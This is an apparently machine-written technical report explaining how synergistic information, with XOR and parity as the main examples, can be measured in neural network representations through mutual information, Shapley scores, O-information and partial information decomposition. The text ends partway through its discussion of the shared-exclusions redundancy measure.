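# Detecting synergistic information in neural representations: XOR tasks, mutual information, probes and bottlenecks

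## Why XOR needs its inputs together

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, its activations, and computes its output from them. Researchers examine these activations to learn what the network has computed about an input. They may check, for instance, whether a certain neuron is active for true sentences and inactive for false ones. Usually they examine the parts one at a time, which works if some part carries the answer on its own but fails if the answer lies only in a combination of parts that each look like noise separately. Such joint information is called synergistic information, or synergy. The standard example is the exclusive or (XOR) of two bits, which equals 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1.

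In this report, the *representation* of an input is the vector of activations that the network produces for it at a chosen layer or component. A *source* is a part of a representation or input whose information we are studying, such as a neuron, a direction, an attention head or a single input bit. The *target* is the variable that the sources may carry information about, such as the correct label or the network's own output.

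Neuroscientists often mean more by "representation" than a vector of activity. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four things that a claim about representation can involve: that a neural response carries information about a feature, that it varies with little else, that it stays the same when other features change, and that the brain uses it downstream. The distinction also matters for artificial networks, because finding information about a target in some activations doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses it.

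### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable Y, written H(Y), measures how uncertain its value is:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where the sum runs over the possible values of Y. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that always lands heads has 0, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who has learned X. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

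I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

The mutual information between X and Y is zero exactly when they are statistically independent, and it cannot exceed H(Y). Any statistical dependence counts in full, however hard it is to exploit, even if an observer would need a complete table of which activations go with which answers.

Let a and b be fair, independent bits and let Y be their XOR. Each row of the truth table then has probability 1/4.

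| a | b | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Y is 1 in two of the four rows, so H(Y) = 1 bit. If an observer learns that a = 0, two rows remain, one with Y = 0 and one with Y = 1, and the observer is as uncertain about Y as before. The same holds for a = 1, so H(Y|a) = 1 and I(a;Y) = 1 − 1 = 0. By symmetry, I(b;Y) = 0. Learning both bits leaves one row and no uncertainty, which gives I(a,b;Y) = 1 bit.

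Griffith and Koch (2012), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, treat XOR as the canonical case of synergy because neither input alone carries any of the bit, so the two must specify it jointly. That argument doesn't work when a single input carries some of the information. If Y is instead the AND of the two bits, the pair carries 0.811 bits about Y and each input alone carries 0.311 (*Functional Information Decomposition*, 2025). Subtracting both single amounts from the pair's total leaves 0.189 bits, which underestimates the synergy if the two inputs overlap in what they carry. Formal measures of synergy exist largely to settle such mixed cases, but they can disagree. Of two earlier measures that Griffith and Koch review, one gives AND 0.189 bits of synergy and the other gives 0.5.

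Whether two sources are synergistic depends on the target. Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann (2014), in *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence*, describe two visual neurons and four equally likely pictures: an empty screen, a short bar in front of one neuron, a short bar in front of the other, and a long bar that covers both. If the target is the picture, each neuron carries 1 bit about it and the pair carries 2, so there is no synergy. If the two neurons behave exactly as before but the target is a third neuron downstream, wired to fire only when exactly one of them fires, each carries 0 bits about the target and the pair carries 1.

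### Parity

XOR extends to any number of bits as parity, where Y is 1 if an odd number of the k bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. If the bits are fair and independent, no proper subset of them carries any information about Y. Any such subset leaves out at least one bit, and flipping that bit flips Y whatever values the others have. Since the omitted bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so is Y. With ten bits, for example, reading nine gives no information about the parity, but reading the tenth as well determines it.

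A search that stops at pairs of bits will miss a three-bit parity completely. Noise does not help the search. *Information Synergy Maximizes the Growth Rate of Heterogeneous Groups* (2023) uses a version in which the output follows the parity rule only with a certain probability. The full group of bits carries 1 bit of information about the output when that probability is 1, and none when it is one half. If the probability is the same for every input, smaller groups carry no information about the output, whatever its value.

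A large amount of information can hide in this way. Taking the XOR of the first of N fair bits with each of the others gives N − 1 new bits. *Quantifying synergistic information using intermediate stochastic variables* (2016) proves that these new bits together have an entropy of N − 1 bits but no mutual information with any single original bit. A representation that held these XORs for a 100-bit input would carry 99 bits about the whole input, but an analyst who tested it for each input bit separately would find no information about any of them.

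### Why no straight line separates XOR

Mutual information sets no limit on how an observer extracts the answer. Most practical analyses do set one. They ask whether the target is *linearly readable*, meaning that a weighted sum of the activations, compared with a threshold, recovers it. XOR fails this test on its raw inputs, and the proof takes a few lines. Suppose there were weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold c such that w₁a + w₂b > c exactly when Y = 1. The four rows of the truth table would then require:

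- from (0,1): w₂ > c
- from (1,0): w₁ > c
- from (0,0): 0 ≤ c
- from (1,1): w₁ + w₂ ≤ c

Adding the conditions for (0,1) and (1,0) gives w₁ + w₂ > 2c, but adding those for (0,0) and (1,1) gives w₁ + w₂ ≤ 2c, so the four conditions cannot all hold.

*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) gives a proof of the same kind and credits the result to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. Their 1969 book *Perceptrons* analysed networks with a single layer of weighted sums and thresholds. The result applies only to those networks; a network with a hidden layer can compute XOR.

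The four XOR inputs are the corners of a square, with Y = 1 at the ends of one diagonal and Y = 0 at the ends of the other. If a line separated the two classes, each diagonal would lie entirely on its own side of the line. This is impossible because the diagonals share a midpoint. Moser and Lunglmayr (2024), in *On the Solvability of the XOR Problem by Spiking Neural Networks*, derive the general result from Radon's theorem, by which any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap. Any four points in the plane therefore have some labelling whose two classes no line can separate.

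How badly a linear model fails on XOR depends on whether it is used for regression or classification. In *Copula Representations and Error Surface Projections for the Exclusive Or Problem*, Freedman (2019) found that the best least-squares fit to the four rows has both weights equal to zero, so it predicts 0.5 for every input. A linear classifier does better because only the side of the threshold counts. The rule "answer 1 if a + b > ½" is wrong only on (1,1), and Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar note that no line can achieve an error rate below 1/4. A linear classifier can therefore reach 75% accuracy on balanced XOR data from the raw input bits, without any processing by a network, even though each bit is uninformative alone.

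One extra coordinate removes the difficulty. Add the product ab, and the four points become, as *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) lists them, (0,0,0), (0,1,0), (1,0,0) and (1,1,1). Only the corner (1,1) has risen off the plane. Freedman repeated the regression with this third column and got an exact formula:

Y = a + b − 2ab.

A threshold of ½ on the right-hand side now classifies every row correctly. The product changes where the points lie but adds no information, because a and b determine it, so I(a,b,ab;Y) is still 1 bit. The new coordinate must be non-linear in a and b. If it were another weighted sum of the two, any plane in the larger space would correspond to a line in the old one.

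### Joint information and linear readability are different things

Raw XOR has two properties that are easy to confuse, though either can occur without the other. Each input on its own carries zero information about the output, which is a statistical property. It depends only on how often values occur together, so relabelling the values doesn't change it. A linear readout also fails, which is a geometric property. It depends on the positions of the points, so changing how often the four rows occur doesn't affect it, as long as all four still occur.

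A linear classifier can fail even when no information is missing. The sum a + b equals 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four rows, and Y is 1 exactly when the sum is 1, so the sum fully determines Y. But no single threshold on the sum can separate the classes, because the value for Y = 1 lies between the two values for Y = 0. The same problem arises inside working networks. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) describes a small network that solves XOR, in which the first layer's weighted sums map the four input points to three places on a straight line, with the two Y = 1 points merged. The classes become linearly separable only after the activation function moves the points so that they no longer lie on one line.

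In the opposite case, each source is uninformative by itself, but a linear readout succeeds. The representation (a, b, ab) is an example if the sources are the two input bits. The example is weaker if all three coordinates count as sources, because the third carries 0.311 bits about Y by itself. Masking gives a clearer example. The representation consists of two activations, N and Y − N, where Y is a fair bit and N is an integer drawn uniformly from 0 to 999, independently of Y. The activation N carries no information about Y. The activation Y − N reveals Y only at its extreme values, −999 and 1, which together have probability 0.001, so it carries 0.001 bits. Almost all the information about Y therefore requires both activations, yet a linear readout that adds them recovers Y every time.

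If every coordinate of a representation carries exactly zero information about Y, no linear readout can separate the two classes perfectly. Each coordinate then has the same average when Y = 0 as when Y = 1, and so does every weighted sum of the coordinates. A sum with equal averages in both classes cannot lie above a threshold throughout one class and at or below it throughout the other. In XOR, the equal averages correspond to the shared midpoint of the two diagonals. The masking example therefore needs more than zero information in some coordinate, but 0.001 bits is enough. In practice, the success or failure of a linear readout is poor evidence of whether a single part carries the information or several parts carry it jointly.

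### How the choice of parts matters

Synergy depends on both the representation and how we divide it into parts. We can see this by measuring the four XOR points along the diagonals of the square instead of its sides, which rotates the axes by 45 degrees and stretches them slightly.

| a | b | a + b | a − b | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
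| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The whole vector still carries 1 bit about Y, because a and b can be computed back from the new coordinates. But now a + b alone carries that bit, and so does a − b, which is 0 when Y = 0 and ±1 when Y = 1. The change of coordinates has therefore made entirely synergistic information entirely redundant. *No More DeLuLu* (2026) uses a − b to solve XOR with a single unit and no hidden layer. The unit has weights 1 and −1, and its response depends on the square of the weighted sum, so its output is positive on the two mixed rows and zero on the others.

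This rotation does not change what a linear readout can extract, because a weighted sum of the new coordinates is also a weighted sum of the old ones, so XOR is still not linearly separable.

Researchers studying a real network therefore have to decide what its parts are. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) state explicitly that the theory does not determine this choice. In a language model, a part could be a neuron, an attention head, an expert (one of several interchangeable sub-networks) or a layer. They want researchers to justify their choice and test its robustness. This seems like a minimum requirement, because changing the axes alone can turn one extreme into the other.

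Synergy also depends on which sources the analyst includes. Griffith and Koch add a third source to XOR that equals Y. The pair (a, b) still determines Y, but on their account the three sources together have no synergy, because the third alone carries all the information about Y. Adding a duplicate of a instead leaves the synergy unchanged. So a layer that contains the two input bits and a neuron that has already computed their XOR would count as having no synergy about Y. Leaving sources out can also hide synergy. Wibral and colleagues warn that a feature of a neural response, such as the exact time of a spike, may carry no information alone and still be indispensable in combination with another, such as the firing rate. An analyst who drops every feature that carries no information on its own would discard both inputs to an XOR.

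### How the input distribution matters

The XOR figures so far assume fair, independent bits. *Understanding interdependency through complex information sharing* (2015) proves that XOR yields the largest possible synergy for two independent binary inputs, and that it does so when both are uniform. If either input is biased, some of the information about the output is available from one input alone.

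Keep a fair, but let b be 1 in 90% of cases. Y is then the opposite of a whenever b = 1, so an observer who sees only a, and guesses its opposite, is right nine times in ten. Y itself is still a fair bit, because a is. The uncertainty left after learning a is that of a 90:10 coin, 0.469 bits, and so

I(a;Y) = 1 − 0.469 ≈ 0.53 bits.

Because b is biased, a now carries information about Y, but knowing b alone still leaves Y at fifty-fifty. The table shows how this changes as b becomes more predictable.

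| Probability that b = 1 | I(a;Y) | I(b;Y) | I(a,b;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.03 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The function is XOR in every row, so a network that computed it would perform the same operations in each. In the last row, however, a alone carries the whole bit, leaving no information that requires both inputs.

A slight bias in the input bits can determine whether a network learns parity at all, even when it barely changes the mutual information between the inputs and the label. In *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) trained a network with one hidden layer on the parity of 5 relevant bits hidden among 128. With fair bits, training failed completely. When each bit was 1 with probability 0.6, training converged to a perfect solution. They attribute the difference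 to the fact that no single input correlates with the label when the bits are fair, while each of the five relevant ones does when the bits are biased. The correlation is slight. If the bits are coded as ±1, each has an average of 0.2, and the average product of a relevant bit and the label is 0.2⁴, or 0.0016. Even four of the five bits together carry only about 0.03 bits of information about the parity. Gradient descent, which improves the weights in small steps, evidently needs some correlation of this kind, but a very small one can be enough.

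However, according to *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023), training on a biased distribution is not sufficient to learn the parity under the uniform distribution. If a quarter of the training bits are ones on average, long inputs rarely contain many more ones than that. With a realistic number of samples, a learner therefore cannot distinguish the intended parity from a rule that matches it when at most three eighths of the bits are ones but computes the parity of a quite different set of bits when more are.

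## Measuring joint information by comparing mutual informations

The XOR calculation compared the information each input carries about Y on its own with the information the two carry together. The same comparison works for any sources and any target, requires only mutual information, and is the basis of several measures of synergy. These measures all give sensible results for XOR, but most measure only the difference between synergy and redundancy, which can be zero when both are large.

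### Three scores for a single source

The usual way to rank the neurons in a layer by their contribution to a target Y is to score each neuron X₁ by the information it carries alone, I(X₁;Y). Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, note that such scores, which relate one feature at a time to the outcome, are common in fields such as computational biology. In XOR, both inputs score zero, so they rank level with neurons that have nothing to do with Y.

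Another option is to start from the full set of sources and ask how much information disappears when one of them is missing. For two sources this is the conditional mutual information

I(X₁;Y|X₂) = H(Y|X₂) − H(Y|X₁,X₂),

which is the reduction in uncertainty about Y when an observer who already knows X₂ learns X₁ as well. In XOR, a scores 1, because it supplies the whole bit to an observer who knows b. This score goes wrong when sources duplicate each other. If X₁ and X₂ are both exact copies of Y, each adds nothing to the other and both score zero.

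The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's profit among its members, gives each source its average contribution over all the orders in which the sources can be added. A source's contribution in a given order is the information it adds to the sources before it. With two sources, X₁ contributes I(X₁;Y) when it comes first and I(X₁;Y|X₂) when it comes second, so each XOR input gets (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 bits. The shares always add up to the total, I(X₁,X₂;Y), because the contributions do so in every order. The Shapley value is the only rule that has this property and also meets a few other fairness conditions, such as giving nothing to a source that never adds information.

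The table gives the three scores of X₁, in bits. In the first three rows X₂ has the same scores.

| Case | Alone | Given X₂ | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y is the XOR of X₁ and X₂ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Y is the AND of X₁ and X₂ | 0.311 | 0.5 | 0.406 |
| X₁ and X₂ are both copies of Y | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| X₁ is a copy of Y, X₂ is unrelated | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley value detects the information in XOR inputs, but it scores them the same as exact copies. An analyst who sees two sources with 0.5 bits each cannot tell whether both are necessary or either is enough alone.

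With three sources, the two simpler scores can fail together. Suppose the sources are the XOR inputs a and b and an exact copy of a. The source a has no information about Y on its own, and it adds none to the other two sources because they already include its copy. Both scores are therefore zero for a, even though every set of sources that determines Y includes a or its copy. The Shapley value gives 1/6 of a bit to a, 1/6 to the copy and 2/3 to b.

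*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares 26 methods for explaining models and finds that most score features in one of these ways or a similar one. Adding or removing single features requires one subset per feature, whereas an exact Shapley value requires all 2^d subsets of d features. For 100 neurons that is about 10³⁰ subsets, so analysts sample random orders in which to add the neurons instead. Shapley scores also shrink as parities get larger, because only the last bit added in each order contributes information, so each bit of a ten-bit parity scores 0.1 bits.

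Analysts usually estimate these quantities by measuring how much a model's cross-entropy loss falls when it has access to a given set of sources. Covert and colleagues show that this drop equals the mutual information if the model is optimal. A weaker model underestimates it. For example, logistic regression on the two XOR bits can do no better than predict 50% for every input, so it would give an estimate of 0 bits for I(a,b;Y), when the true value is 1 bit. According to Covert and colleagues, the model being explained need not be optimal if the target is its own output instead of the correct label. But the analyst must then fill in the missing features with values that are realistic given the remaining ones.

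None of the three scores shows that a network uses a source. Suppose a network's output depends only on X₁, but X₂ always has the same value as X₁ in the data. X₂ then gets half the Shapley credit for an output it doesn't affect. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) makes this objection to Shapley scores. The objection is serious if we want to know how the network computes its output, and Covert and colleagues suggest intervening on the model to answer that question. But X₂ should get the credit if we want to know where information about Y is available.

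### Interaction information

In the table above, what distinguishes XOR from copying is the gap between a source's score alone and its score given the other source. This gap is the interaction information:

I(X₁;Y|X₂) − I(X₁;Y) = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y).

The two sides are equal because the pair's information is I(X₂;Y) plus whatever X₁ adds to it. The right-hand side treats the sources alike, so the gap is the same for both. For two sources, Griffith and Koch call this quantity whole-minus-sum synergy. In bits, it comes to:

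- XOR: 1 − 0 − 0 = +1
- two copies of the target: 1 − 1 − 1 = −1
- AND: 0.811 − 2 × 0.311 = +0.189
- two sources that each carry a different bit of a two-bit target: 2 − 1 − 1 = 0

Here a positive value means that synergy outweighs redundancy, but many authors use the opposite sign. Chicharro and Panzeri (2016) write in *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* that researchers have traditionally taken positive values of interaction information, or co-information, as a sign of redundancy. Bettencourt, Stephens and colleagues use this convention for groups of three neurons in *The functional structure of cortical neuronal networks grown in vitro*, where their table lists XOR at −1 and a chain of copies at +1. A reader can usually identify a paper's convention from the sign it gives XOR.

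Interaction information doesn't change if the target and a source swap roles, so it also equals I(X₁;X₂|Y) − I(X₁;X₂), the amount by which learning Y increases the dependence between the sources. The XOR inputs are independent, but given Y = 1, each input determines the other.

The choice of sources can also determine the sign of the interaction information before anything is measured. Bettencourt and colleagues prove that three variables in a chain, where the first affects the last only through the middle one, can never have net synergy. Successive layers of a network without skip connections form such a chain with the network's output. Any information the earlier layer carries about the output is also in the later layer, so I(X₁;Y|X₂) = 0 and the interaction information cannot be positive. To find synergy, an analyst has to compare parts that work in parallel, such as neurons in the same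 layer.

### When redundancy and synergy cancel

Chicharro and Panzeri explain the subtraction using partial information decomposition, which tries to measure redundant, unique and synergistic information separately. A source alone carries its redundant plus its unique information. When the other source is already known, it adds its unique information plus the synergy. Subtracting the first quantity from the second cancels the unique information and leaves synergy minus redundancy.

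An example from Griffith and Koch shows why this can mislead. Let a, b and c be fair, independent bits, and let

X₁ = (c, a), X₂ = (c, b), Y = (c, a XOR b).

The target Y has two bits, c and a XOR b. Either source alone reveals c, so that bit is redundant. Determining a XOR b requires both sources, and neither alone gives any information about it, so that bit is synergistic. Each source alone carries 1 bit about Y and the pair carries 2, so the interaction information is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. Griffith and Koch point out that every value of Y conveys one redundant bit and one synergistic bit, so the two cancel at each value and not only on average.

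The three contribution scores also fail to distinguish this case from one in which each source supplies its own bit of the target. In both cases, each source scores 1 bit alone, 1 bit given the other and 1 bit on the Shapley average.

*Multivariate Dependence Beyond Shannon Information* (2016) shows that no other combination of entropies can reveal the difference. It constructs two systems of three variables, one with only pairwise relations and one with a three-way relation. As *Invariant components of synergy, redundancy, and unique information among three variables* (2017) describes it, the three-way system consists of one bit that all three variables share plus an XOR, which is the structure of Griffith and Koch's example. In the pairwise system, each pair of variables shares a separate bit: X₁ = (p, q), X₂ = (q, r) and Y = (r, p), where p, q and r are fair bits.

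| Bits | Shared bit plus XOR | Pairwise bits only |
|---|---|---|
| I(X₁;Y) | 1 | 1 |
| I(X₂;Y) | 1 | 1 |
| I(X₁;X₂) | 1 | 1 |
| I(X₁,X₂;Y) | 2 | 2 |
| Interaction information | 0 | 0 |
| Redundant information about Y | 1 | 0 |
| Synergistic information about Y | 1 | 0 |

In both systems, each variable has an entropy of 2 bits, while each pair and the whole triple have 3 bits, so any formula that uses only these entropies gives the same result for both. *Higher-Order Interactions and Their Duals Reveal Synergy and Logical Dependence beyond Shannon-Information* (2022) lists more than a dozen measures that fail to distinguish the two systems, and proposes a different kind of three-way interaction that is zero for the pairwise system and negative for the other. Partial information decomposition also distinguishes them. According to the 2022 paper, the inventors of the two systems objected that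 the decomposition is not a natural measure because it requires choosing one variable as the output. This objection is weaker for neural networks, where the analyst has usually chosen a target already.

Bettencourt and colleagues interpret a value of zero as a sign that at least one variable is independent of the others, and therefore that no real three-variable structure exists. Both columns of the table are counterexamples, because no variable in either system is independent of the other two.

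An analyst can avoid the cancellation by measuring the parts of the target separately. In Griffith and Koch's example, the interaction information is −1 when the target is c alone and +1 when it is a XOR b alone. The analyst must know in advance how to split the target, which is easy in a constructed example but may be hard for the output of a trained network.

Griffith and Koch show that whole-minus-sum never exceeds the synergy. A clearly positive result is therefore evidence of synergy, as long as it isn't an artefact of too few samples, but a zero or negative result doesn't rule synergy out.

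### More than two sources

Whole-minus-sum extends to any number of sources by subtracting the information each one carries alone from the total. Griffith and Koch note that this counts redundancy several times. Adding a third source equal to c to their example leaves the total information about Y at 2 bits but raises the sum of the individual amounts to 3, so the result drops from 0 to −1 even though the XOR bit is as synergistic as before. Whole-minus-sum therefore becomes a looser lower bound on synergy as sources accumulate, which is a problem for layers with thousands of neurons.

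Another extension of interaction information sums the entropies of all subsets of the variables with alternating signs. *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2019) shows that for parity this quantity flips between −1 and +1 as the number of variables grows. With four variables, it is +1 both for three fair bits with their parity and for four copies of one bit. *Characterising directed and undirected metrics of high-order interdependence* (2024) uses it only for three variables, because with more it has no simple interpretation in terms of redundancy and synergy.

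Rosas and colleagues propose the O-information instead. It is the difference between two older measures of how strongly a group of variables depend on one another. The total correlation,

C = H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁,…,Xₙ),

is the amount by which describing every variable separately overstates the uncertainty about the whole group. The dual total correlation,

B = H(X₁,…,Xₙ) − [H(X₁|rest) + … + H(Xₙ|rest)],

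is the part of the group's entropy that remains after removing what only one variable can reveal. In each bracketed term, "rest" stands for all the other variables. The O-information is Ω = C − B.

For the XOR triple (a, b, Y), each variable has an entropy of 1 bit and their joint entropy is 2 bits, so C = 3 − 2 = 1. Any two of the variables determine the third, so the entropy of each variable given the other two is zero and B = 2. The O-information is 1 − 2 = −1. For three copies of one bit, C = 3 − 1 = 2 and B = 1, so the O-information is +1. Negative O-information therefore indicates synergy. For three variables, the O-information is the interaction information defined above with its sign reversed.

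| System | C | B | Ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fair bits and their XOR | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Three copies of one bit | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Three fair bits and their parity | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Four copies of one bit | 3 | 1 | +2 |

Unlike the alternating sum, the O-information keeps its sign as the system grows. Rosas and colleagues prove that for n binary variables it ranges from 2 − n, which only parity reaches, to n − 2, which only copying reaches. In their simulations of groups of five binary variables with random interactions, the O-information was usually close to zero when only pairs interacted, and it became negative as they allowed interactions among larger groups.

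Computing Ω for n variables takes only 2n + 1 entropies, far fewer than an exact Shapley value requires, but some of them involve nearly all the variables at once. In a study of Baroque music, Rosas and colleagues treated the four voices of Bach's chorales as variables with 13 possible values each. They had roughly 40,000 observed chords from which to estimate the probabilities of 28,561 possible ones. Entropies of continuous activations are even harder to estimate. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) notes that estimating measures such as Ω from data requires either density estimation or parametric assumptions, typically that the variables are Gaussian.

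The O-information also has no target variable. Including Y as one of the variables makes Ω mix the information the sources carry about Y with the dependence among the sources. If a layer contains two independent fair bits and their XOR, and Y is an unrelated coin flip, the four variables have Ω = −1 even though the layer carries no information about Y, while whole-minus-sum correctly gives zero.

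The choice of measure thus depends on the question. *Multivariate information measures* (2011) argues that none of the competing measures of synergy can be called correct, because researchers never agreed precisely on what they were trying to measure.

### Why a net number doesn't identify the parts

Cancellation is harder to notice in larger systems. Rosas and colleagues prove that O-information is additive across independent subsystems. If three neurons form an XOR triple and three others are copies of one another, the six together have Ω = −1 + 1 = 0. A system consisting only of separate correlated pairs also has Ω = 0. Ω constrains individual pairs only near its extremes. For ten binary variables, where the minimum is −8, Ω = −6 places no limit on how strongly any particular pair is correlated.

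Even without any cancellation, a single number for the whole group cannot identify which sources act together. If the sources are four fair, independent bits a, b, d and e, whole-minus-sum equals +1 whether Y is a XOR b, d XOR e, or the parity of all four.

Shapley values distinguish these three targets. They give 0.5 bits to each of the two relevant sources when Y is a two-bit XOR, and 0.25 bits to each of the four when Y is the full parity. But they don't show which sources are combined. Every source gets 0.5 bits whether Y consists of the two bits a XOR b and d XOR e or the two bits a XOR d and b XOR e.

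The analyst has to measure groups of sources to find the partners. In the first of these two systems, the pair (a, b) carries 1 bit about Y and the pair (a, d) carries none, while in the second the reverse is true. Four sources form only six pairs, but a layer of 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 3.9 million groups of four.

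## Splitting information into redundant, unique and synergistic parts

Interaction information gives only the difference between synergy and redundancy, so it is zero when the two cancel. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, set out to measure them separately. Their partial information decomposition (PID) divides the information that two sources carry about a target into four parts:

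- redundant information R, which each source provides on its own
- unique information U₁, which X₁ provides and X₂ does not
- unique information U₂, which X₂ provides and X₁ does not
- synergistic information S, which only the two together provide

Three equations link these parts to mutual informations:

I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

The joint probabilities determine the left side of each equation, but three equations are not enough to solve for four unknowns. PID therefore needs one more definition, and most researchers define R. The unique parts then follow by subtraction, and S is the interaction information plus R.

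### What the equations settle on their own

If no part may be negative, the equations restrict R to a range. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, derive it as

I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y) − I(X₁,X₂;Y) ≤ R ≤ min{I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y)}.

For XOR, the upper limit on R is zero because neither input alone carries any information about the output. Any definition of redundancy that rules out negative parts therefore gives R = U₁ = U₂ = 0 and S = 1 bit.

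For AND, where each input carries 0.311 bits and the pair carries 0.811, the redundancy R can be anything from 0 to 0.311, and the synergy S is always 0.189 more than R. Most common measures set R to 0.311, which leaves no unique information and 0.5 bits of synergy. Griffith and Koch (2012) set R to 0, which leaves 0.311 unique bits for each input and 0.189 synergistic bits. They argued that the inputs cannot provide overlapping information about the output because they are independent. Kolchinsky (2019), in *A novel approach to multivariate redundancy and synergy*, describes a distinction that explains the disagreement. Source redundancy requires the sources to be correlated with each other, while mechanistic redundancy requires only that they relate to the target in similar ways. The AND inputs meet the second condition because a 0 on either input rules out an output of 1.

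Griffith and Koch's cancellation example combines a shared bit with an XOR. Each source carries 1 bit and the pair carries 2, so the redundancy R can be anything from 0 to 1, the synergy S equals R, and each unique part is 1 − R. The intended answer is R = 1 and S = 1, but the equations also allow R = 0 and S = 0, with each source contributing one unique bit.

That second answer seems right for a different system, in which X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits and the target Y = (X₁,X₂) is a copy of both. Each source again carries 1 bit about Y, and the pair carries 2. Any definition of R that uses only the three mutual informations must therefore give the same answer for the copy and the cancellation example. If both intuitions are correct, that answer must be wrong for at least one of them.

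### Four ways to supply the missing definition

Williams and Beer define redundancy by looking at each value of the target separately. The specific information that a source X provides about the value y is

I(Y=y;X) = Σ p(x|y) log₂[p(y|x)/p(y)],

where the sum runs over the values of X. This is how much less surprising y becomes, on average, to someone who sees X. Redundancy is the smaller of the two sources' amounts, averaged over the target's values:

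I_min = Σ p(y) min{I(Y=y;X₁), I(Y=y;X₂)}.

In their worked example, Y is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, X₁ shows only whether Y is 2, and X₂ shows only whether Y is 1. When Y = 2, X₁ reveals the value, which is worth log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. X₂ only rules out the value 1, which raises the probability of the true value from 1/3 to 1/2 and is worth 0.585 bits. The smaller amount is therefore 0.585 bits, and by symmetry it is the same when Y = 1. When Y = 0, both sources provide 0.585 bits. The redundancy is therefore 0.585 bits, and the equations give a third of a bit to each of the other three parts.

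Synergy, unlike interaction information, depends on which of the three variables is the target. In this example, Y and X₂ have no synergy about X₁, because Y alone determines X₁.

A simpler definition, minimum mutual information (MMI), takes the minimum after averaging:

R = min{I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y)}.

In the same example each source carries 0.918 bits in total, so MMI gives 0.918 bits of redundancy, no unique information and 0.667 bits of synergy. It ignores the fact that the sources are informative about different values of Y. Under MMI the source with less information never has any unique information, and the synergy reduces to

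S = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − max{I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y)}.

MMI therefore counts any information the pair provides beyond the better source as synergy, even if the other source only adds an unrelated fact. Riedl and Rosas call MMI canonical for Gaussian variables but warn that it may be unsuitable for other variables, though it still gives an upper bound on their redundancy. The warning matters for language models because researchers have used MMI in a time-lagged decomposition of attention heads.

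In *Quantifying unique information* (2013), Bertschinger and colleagues define unique information first. Wibral and colleagues explain the idea with a person, Alice, who sees only X₁. If X₁ has unique information about Y, Alice should be able to prove that she knows something that a person who sees only X₂ does not. One way is to do better in some decision that depends on Y. How well Alice can do depends only on the joint distribution of X₁ and Y, and how well her rival can do depends only on that of X₂ and Y. Unique information should therefore stay the same if we change how the sources relate to each other but leave those two distributions alone. The definition searches all joint distributions Q that do so:

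U₁ = min over Q of I_Q(X₁;Y|X₂).

The chain rule of mutual information turns this into an equally simple formula for synergy, which is the pair's actual information minus the least it could have under any such Q:

S = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − min over Q of I_Q(X₁,X₂;Y).

In XOR, each input is independent of the output, so one permitted Q makes all three variables independent. Under that Q, the pair carries no information about Y, so the whole bit is synergistic. In AND, the two inputs have the same joint distribution with the output, so Q can make them identical. X₁ then adds no information about Y beyond X₂, which leaves no unique information and 0.311 bits of redundant information. In the two-bit copy, Y determines both sources, so the original distribution is the only permitted Q and each source keeps 1 bit of unique information. The minimisation can rarely be solved this directly for real data, and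 *Computing the Unique Information* (2017) develops an iterative algorithm for it.

In *A Measure of Synergy Based on Union Information*, Gomes and Figueiredo (2024) agree with earlier critics in rejecting this definition's assumption that redundant and unique information are always independent of how the sources relate to each other. The definition also covers only two sources.

Shared exclusions, a measure by Makkeh and colleagues, changes one word in the formula for mutual information. As Ehrlich, Schick-Poland and colleagues (2024), in *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions*, present it, the pair's information is the average of log₂[p(y | X₁=x₁ and X₂=x₂)/p(y)]. Redundancy replaces "and" with "or":

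R = average of log₂[p(y | X₁=x₁ or X₂=x₂)/p(y)].

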